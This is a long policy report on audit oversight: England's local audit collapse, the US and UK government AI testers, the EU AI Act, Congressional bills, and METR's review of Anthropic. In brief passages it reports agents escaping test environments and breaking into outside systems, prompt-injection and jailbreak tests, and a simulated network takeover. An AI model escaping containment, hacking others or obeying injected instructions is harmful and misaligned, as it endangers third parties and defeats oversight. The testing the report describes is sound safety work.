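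The savings on audits came from the Commission itself. In 2012 it transferred its in-house audit work to private firms and cut fees by 40%, which it expected to save local bodies £250 million over five years. Accountancy Age's *Last post sounds for Audit Commission as it bequeaths further savings* (2014) reported that its last chairman, Jeremy Newman, credited bulk buying for the low prices. Ministers were promoting the opposite approach, local choice. According to City AM's *Audit watchdog to cut fees after making savings*, the chief executive, Eugene Sullivan, welcomed the savings but regretted losing a publicly owned audit service.

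The Local Audit and Accountability Act, which authorised the closure, became law on January 30, 2014. By then ministers had already removed most of the Commission's working capacity. Inspections had stopped, and only a small staff remained to oversee the contracts.

### Seven jobs, six owners

The Audit Commission published a list of its successors before it closed. Its main jobs went to these bodies:

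| The Commission's job | Who took it over |
|---|---|
| Appointing auditors, setting fees, managing contracts | Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the Local Government Association |
| Writing the code of audit practice | National Audit Office, which audits central government |
| Checking the quality of the largest local audits | Financial Reporting Council, the regulator of company audits |
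| Checking the quality of other local audits | Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) |
| National value-for-money studies | National Audit Office |
| Matching data to find fraud | Cabinet Office |
| Inspecting councils that might be failing | The communities secretary |

The communities department kept general oversight of councils, but no body was responsible for making the audit system work. In 2018 Sir John Kingman reviewed the Financial Reporting Council for the government and found the audit structure "fragmented and piecemeal", with nobody looking for problems across the whole system.

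For the audits of 2023-24 to 2027-28, 470 of the 475 eligible bodies asked Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) to choose their auditor instead of choosing one themselves. PSAA bought audits in bulk, as the Audit Commission had done, but did not have the Commission's other powers.

### Audits finished on time

The figures below come from the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) and, for later years, from PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* (2026). Councils' financial years end on March 31.

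| Accounts for | Deadline for audited accounts | Months after year end | Audits finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014-15 | September 30, 2015 | 6 | 97% |
| 2015-16 | September 30, 2016 | 6 | 97% |
| 2016-17 | September 30, 2017 | 6 | 95% |
| 2017-18 | July 31, 2018 | 4 | 87% |
| 2018-19 | July 31, 2019 | 4 | 57% |
| 2019-20 | November 30, 2020 | 8 | 45% |
| 2020-21 | September 30, 2021 | 6 | 9% |
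| 2021-22 | November 30, 2022 | 8 | 12% |
| 2022-23 | September 30, 2023 | 6 | 1% |
| 2023-24 | February 28, 2025 | 11 | 90% |
| 2024-25 | February 27, 2026 | 11 | 92% |

The recovery in the last two rows is mostly due to a new rule that requires auditors to report by the deadline even if they have not finished the audit.

By November 2022 auditors had still not issued 632 late opinions, 221 of them for 2020-21 or earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023). The backlog later reached almost 1,000, according to ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026).

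The communities department used to treat a late audit opinion as a sign that something might be wrong at a council. Once most opinions were late, it lost that warning. Auditors still used their power to publish urgent reports in the public interest, for example on Nottingham in August 2020 and Croydon that October.

### Firms and fees

Few firms wanted the work. Five won contracts in PSAA's 2017 tender, and two of them together held 70% of the market. Six won contracts in the 2022 tender, as BDO and Deloitte dropped out and KPMG, Azets and Bishop Fleming came in. More firms may have bid, but the first round of the 2022 tender secured auditors for only 96.5% of the work, and PSAA had to hold a hurried second round for most of the rest.

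PSAA based half of each bid's score on price in 2017. In 2022 it cut that share to 20% and told councils to expect fees to rise by 150%. A council whose fee fell from £100 to £60 with the Commission's 2012 cut would pay £150 after such a rise. The comparison is rough, because fees changed in other ways between those dates and auditors now do more work, but a good part of the earlier saving seems to have been temporary. The government also gave local bodies £60 million over four years towards audit and reporting costs.

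### How much of this came from abolition

The timing suggests that abolition alone did not cause the delays. At least 95% of audits finished on time for each of the first three sets of accounts after the Commission closed. But auditors did that work, and the next year's, under contracts that the Commission had signed. In 2018-19, the first year under PSAA's own contracts, the share finished on time fell by 30 percentage points.

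The government also brought the deadline forward by two months, starting with the 2017-18 accounts, to encourage closer monitoring of councils' finances. The earlier deadline probably explains some of that year's fall in the share of audits finished on time, from 95% to 87%. But the deadline did not change the next year, when the share fell to 57%. The pandemic made delays worse from 2020 but cannot explain the earlier fall.

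Stricter regulation better explains the delays. After Carillion, a large government contractor, collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council demanded more evidence from auditors, especially on the value of property and pensions. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, told members of parliament (MPs) that this "ratcheting up" was a major cause of the delays, as ITV News' *MPs warn audit backlog threatens transparency over £100 billion spend* (2023) reported. The regulator would presumably have become stricter even if the Commission had survived.

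The staff shortages have more than one cause. Only a "key audit partner" can sign off a council's audit, and in early 2023 the register listed 99, most of them probably over 50. Dunton (2023), in *DLUHC gets new warning on crisis in local government audit*, traces the shortage of auditors to the abolition, which is plausible because the Commission's own practice had employed many of the specialists. But the National Audit Office also heard that auditors found the work stressful and poorly rewarded. Councils' finance teams were short of qualified people too, although the abolition had not affected them.

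Research for Action, a group that has investigated local audit for nearly a decade, argues that the abolition created the crisis. The Local Government Association (LGA) says the causes are complex, but it set up PSAA and so has an interest in the question.

Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom would help to settle this, but the available evidence is thin. All 11 councils in Northern Ireland, where a public official is the local government auditor, received clean opinions for 2024-25, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Local Government Auditor's Report 2026* (2026). Those councils had a combined income of only £1.3 billion, while English local bodies spend about £100 billion a year. In Scotland, which also has a public audit body, the 2023-24 audit of Clackmannanshire Council finished nearly two years late, though Audit Scotland's *Collective leadership needed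 to tackle significant audit delays at Clackmannanshire Council* reports that the council had repeatedly failed to produce its accounts on time.

Most likely, other pressures started the delays and the new structure kept anyone from correcting them. The Financial Reporting Council increased the work required for an audit. PSAA paid fees based on firms' 2017 bids, which no longer matched the cost, and believed it had no power to write a delivery date into the contracts. The law set a deadline for councils to publish but none for auditors to finish. A council that missed the deadline only had to post a notice explaining why.

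A firm therefore lost little by being late but could be penalised for poor work, so most firms would sensibly choose to be late. In January 2022 the regulator imposed its first fine over a local audit, of £250,000. The Audit Commission had controlled the code, the fees and the appointments, so it could have adjusted one to fit another. It might not have done so, since it had itself cut fees by 40%.

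### The Redmond Review and the missing leader

In 2019 the government asked Sir Tony Redmond to review local audit. The Redmond Review, published in September 2020, questioned whether audits gave full assurance about every council's finances and found that fees were too low for auditors to do the job satisfactorily. Its main proposal was an Office of Local Audit and Regulation, which would buy the audits, manage the contracts, write the audit code and regulate quality.

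The government rejected the idea of a single body in May 2021. It wanted PSAA to go on buying audits, and a planned company-audit regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, to lead the system. It saw a conflict of interest in having one body hire the auditors and judge their work, because that body may be reluctant to expose its own bad choices. The concern is reasonable, but the plan depended on a regulator that did not yet exist. Ministers first expected it to be set up in 2023, then in 2024 at the earliest.

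In June 2023 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, called local audit "close to breaking point" and criticised "sticking plaster approaches", according to ICAEW's *PAC pressing need to establish local audit system leader* (2023). That November another committee of MPs asked for an annual legal deadline, WiredGov reported.

### Deadlines and disclaimed opinions

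The government elected in July 2024 set deadlines, which it calls backstops, by which public bodies must publish their accounts with an auditor's opinion. The first, on December 13, 2024, covered every unaudited year up to 2022-23. An auditor who has not finished by the deadline issues a "disclaimed" opinion, which means there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) shows the result for the 2024-25 accounts of the 457 bodies in its scheme at the February 27, 2026 deadline.

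| Opinion | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 183 | 40% |
| Disclaimed because of the deadline | 188 | 41% |
| Qualified (a reservation about part of the accounts) because of the deadline | 43 | 9% |
| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 7 | 2% |
| Not delivered | 36 | 8% |

For 2023-24 the deadline had produced 217 disclaimed opinions by its date and 243 a year later, as late auditors reported.

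The local government minister, Alison McGovern, told MPs in March 2026 that the backstop deadlines had "successfully cleared the backlog" (UK Parliament, *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*, 2026). The backlog of missing opinions has mostly gone, but for many bodies nobody has checked the accounts properly. The deadlines let auditors stop working through old accounts and turn to recent ones, and without them the backlog might have kept growing.

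Restoring normal audits will take years, because an auditor needs reliable closing figures from one year to check the next year's accounts. Of the audit opinions published for 2024-25, 9% had improved from disclaimed to qualified and almost 3% from disclaimed to clean.

### The Local Audit Office

In December 2024 the government proposed a single body similar to the one Redmond had recommended, and in 2026 Parliament created it in the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act. The Local Audit Office opened on December 1, 2026. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the office will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set their standards. The communities secretary can already ask the office to examine bodies whose accounts are repeatedly late or inadequate, and the office will publish a summary of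 its findings.

Under the government's plan, the office will take on regulation and standards first, then its other duties in stages until April 2027. PSAA expects its staff to move there by then, so one body will again be responsible for appointments, fees and the code. The government's *Local Audit Transition Plan* also calls for some publicly owned audit capacity, which England has lacked since 2012, and a formal process for escalating auditors' serious concerns. The conflict of interest that ministers cited in 2021 will return, and the office will need some outside check on how well it chooses firms.

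The government chose Bill Butler as its preferred candidate for chair, and a committee of MPs endorsed the choice in June, according to Eichler's *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair* (2026). The communities ministry's plan of November 30, *Overhauling the local audit system* (MHCLG, 2026), opened a consultation on what to do with any surplus that PSAA holds. The plan's published summary gives neither a budget for the new office nor a rule on who will set one. If the office were funded by audit fees, it would not have to negotiate its budget with the Treasury every year, but ministers could still close it, as they did the Audit Commission, which earned 86% of its income from fees.

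The same plan would abolish the 2015 code that requires councils to publish details of their spending, which Pickles had relied on to equip his armchair auditors. A separate code for the smallest authorities would remain.

### The National Audit Office's budget

The National Audit Office has much stronger protection from ministers. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. A group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission examines the office's budget request and puts it to the House. The Treasury can advise the MPs but does not set the figure. In the United States, the White House can use the president's budget to propose less money for an inspector general than the inspector general requested.

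The arrangement has probably protected the National Audit Office, though the evidence is indirect. The same government that closed the Audit Commission in 2015 gave the office new duties, including the code of audit practice. But the two bodies differed in more than their budgets, since the National Audit Office worked for Parliament and did not rate councils. Ministers therefore had less reason to attack it and would have found it harder to close. MPs can also approve less money than the office requests, so the arrangement protects it better against a minister's retaliation than against general spending cuts.

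The National Audit Office has a secure budget, but the failure of local audit still disrupted its work. It needs local auditors' figures on pensions to sign off some departments' accounts, and the Ministry of Justice's accounts for 2021-22 came months late partly for that reason. The accounts for the whole public sector, which include councils, had received a disclaimed opinion two years in a row by February 2026. *Step change needed in government financial management*, the office's preview of a speech by Davies that month, quotes him calling English local government "a cautionary tale".

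## Government testers of AI models: the US centre and the UK institute

An inspector general's statute lists the records the office may see. The two government bodies that test the most capable AI models, one in the US Commerce Department and one in Britain's technology ministry, have no such statute. The Biden administration and Rishi Sunak's government set them up in late 2023 without legislation. Each can examine an unreleased model only if the company that trained it agrees.

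### The US centre under three names

The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its job was to test advanced models and write guidelines for making them safe. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

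In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He could do this alone because Congress had never authorised the body, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Its mission also changed, and it became "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its tests focused on national security, including whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

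It also took on work that has little to do with checking developers. In early 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which NIST presented as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes an agreement to help federal agencies assess the AI tools they use.

The centre had little money for this work. Congress provides $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the total to about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

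The centre's leadership was unstable in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since August.

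The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why.

By October the US testing centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the preferred term for AI. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that the State Department ordered its staff to use the term too but left legal language unchanged. No statute had created the testing centre, so it had no legal name to preserve.

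Its reporting line changed as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story from October 12, describes a plan to put three senior officials under Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

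Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The effect of the move itself is hard to judge, because the administration had already stopped publication in June, when the centre still answered to the Commerce Department. But the White House may already have had a say, since a Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October.

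Unlike an inspector general, the centre's director has no legal right to have reports passed on to Congress.

### Agreements and refusals

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen.

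Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A normal version might refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, and testers would then learn that the safeguard works but not whether the model could give the explanation without it. They need to know both, since clever users or people who steal the model may get around the safeguard.

The agreements are valuable to CAISI because outsiders cannot obtain such versions. But the terms can be renegotiated, and the 2026 agreements changed the earlier ones to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan.

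If a developer refuses to cooperate, CAISI has no legal power to demand its model, fine it or delay a release. Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on CAISI's findings. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight.

That goes a little too far, because developers do fix problems that testers show them, and NIST describes voluntary improvements as one purpose of the agreements. But a company has a much stronger commercial reason to fix a security hole than to delay a profitable release because the testers are uneasy.

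Other parts of the US government can block or delay AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the test results had little influence and that the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders. A developer may therefore cooperate with CAISI to stay on good terms with officials who can block its products, but this incentive depends on who holds those offices.

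In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

### The UK institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Like its American counterpart, the institute turned towards national security and crime. It now focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

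AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no founding statute or regulatory powers, and it also tests unreleased models by agreement. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make the companies' commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. AISI still lacked direct regulatory powers in July 2026.

The UK's AISI has much more money and staff than the US's CAISI. Transformer reported that AISI's funding was almost six times CAISI's $15 million, and ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million appropriation was about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, although the UK has a much smaller AI industry to test.

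AISI's funding seems to have bought it influence. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence, since developers choose what to put in those documents and CAISI may have reported classified findings privately. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

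A new government could undo all of this without a vote in Parliament. So far, though, the institute's budget and access to ministers have mattered more than its legal status, which is as weak as CAISI's.

### One evaluation from each

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 sets of test tasks. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

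CAISI also tested security. Its staff gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American models. In another test, which used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

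The security gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. But the choice of DeepSeek suited an administration that wants the world to buy American AI, and CAISI did not need permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The report therefore shows that the centre could do competent work, but not that it could publish an equally damning report on an American developer that had given it access.

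AISI published a test of that more delicate kind in April 2026. It covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. One exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting to complete takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

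The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. It did give the public an outside measurement of a model that few people could use. The finding was consistent with Anthropic's own warnings, which probably made it easier to publish than one that contradicted them.

Both evaluations measured what models could do, but not whether the developer followed its own safety rules, kept its models secure or told the truth about its internal tests. Checking those things would require access to the company's records and staff.

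### The European Commission

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the legal power that the American and British testers lack. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models because negotiators "scrambled to modify" it when generative AI took off, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Commission's enforcement powers over those models took effect on August 2, 2026.

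The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and, where necessary, its source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

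A developer that refuses access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €900 million. Few companies would accept such a fine to keep a model from evaluators, although some might delay a European release to avoid having to choose between the two.

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

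Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. The exemption is useful because researchers should not need a regulator's approval for each experiment. But if it applied to everything a developer did before release, the Commission could do little about accidents in the laboratory, where the most capable models are and where a growing share of the risk may lie.

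The exemption has limits that may help the Commission. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers has affected the real world. The developers could reply that they meant to run a simulation, and that the Act defines real-world testing as something done on purpose. The exemption also applies only before a model reaches the market, so it would be harder to invoke for one already on sale in Europe. No court has ruled on these questions.

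### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had in late 2026 for regulating the most capable models (often called frontier models). All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what a developer must do before release.

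| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| How the government can stop a model | Temporary emergency orders | Refusing approval | Blocking release, or an emergency halt |

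The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original bill in July, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte's formal backing. The July bill would have overridden state laws on AI safety audits and incident reporting. The revision would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details below come from the July version and may have changed.

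The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint an under secretary for AI security to write the rules and license private organisations to assess developers. The heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the developer was controlling the risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

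The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is loose because a developer could justify a large risk by forecasting larger benefits, and forecasts of AI's benefits are often enormous.

The licensing rules are more carefully designed. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This would give the organisation a strong incentive to put its doubts in writing.

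An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one. Renewing the restriction would require a new finding, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

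These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which would protect developers from improvised decisions like those of June 2026. But if the secretary chose not to act, the government would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary restraint is unstable because a company that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors.

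The SAFE AI Act, a draft circulated for comment, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

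Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, or around the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would have to use them with whatever evaluators the government had by then.

### Who would pay for the testing

Hashim and colleagues give no budget for any of the three bills, and the summary of the July FRONTIER Act has no section on funding. This matters most for the SAFE AI Act, which relies on government staff. For example, placing ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $250,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $12.5 million a year. That is more than CAISI's whole appropriation, even without the cost of computing.

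In a commentary on another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a required test before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. The case for independence weakened in 2026, when the White House removed CAISI's director and the administration stopped the centre's reports. Private testers would be free of that kind of control, but the developers would be their customers.

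Congress has considered other bills that would give CAISI a legal basis and more money. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, more than the British institute receives. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would override so many state laws.

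A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and authorise $20 million. Members of the House science committee wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly appropriation.

A statute would make the centre harder to close or redirect, and might help it recruit, but it would not keep the White House from dismissing its head. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the act's summary includes no fixed term or protection from removal.

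None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so a bill would become law only if he changed his mind or many Republicans voted for it.

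## Outside auditors of AI developers: the Illinois law and METR's reviews

The federal bills must wait for a new Congress, but Illinois has already made outside audits of AI developers compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028. Until then, the closest thing to an audit of a leading developer is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 at the company's invitation.

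### What Illinois requires

California and New York already require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Neither state requires an outside party to check whether the company follows its framework, but an audit under the Illinois law could do so.

Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from those two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each must "retain" an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

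Summaries of the Act differ on what the auditor examines. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes an audit of whether the developer complies with its own framework. The Illinois Senate Democrats, whose member sponsored the bill, describe an audit of compliance with the law. The second would be broader, because the law also requires a transparency report before each new model and a report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Under the first, a developer could easily pass by promising little in its framework. The law limits this problem by setting the framework's topics. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists them as risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company.

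The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, which presumably rules out owning shares but not collecting a fee. The auditor must also have suitable experience, receive all the materials the audit needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Union's maximum fine for refusing access to a model is at least 15 times that share of revenue.

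If Congress creates its own audit requirement, the Illinois one may not add much. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency must list federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and that developers can satisfy the state's rules by complying with the listed ones.

### How METR estimated the pace of progress

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone planned for.

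Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to train models), records of how efficient its algorithms had become, staff surveys, counts of code written, and internal analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews did not cover the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld a few items. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list at length.

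METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

An outsider with only the published models would have reached a lower figure. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

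METR then looked for the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet do the most important work alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought, and because making each person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

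Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so real-world ability may have grown more slowly. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report's opening pages, also mentions disagreement inside the team.

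### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on that material.

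Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

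The second reason is serious, because a recipe for faster progress would increase the danger METR was investigating. But outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic cut for safety and which for business reasons. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Some readers want Congress to obtain the full report, and thezvi endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

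The problem had been smaller a year earlier. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic gave.

The November report is also an imperfect test of whether Anthropic would allow a damaging finding to be published. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast.

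### The August risk report

METR's second report that day was more critical of the company. Anthropic's August 2026 report, one of a regular series on the risks of its models, acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

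METR's central figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement about doubling. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. METR's estimate is also for October, not August. The complaint therefore seems to be about the general picture the report gave, and the redactions limited how precisely METR could explain it.

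It was METR's second criticism in six months of the same part of Anthropic's reporting. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR cannot make Anthropic correct a report. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the November findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, but the company got to decide what the policy required.

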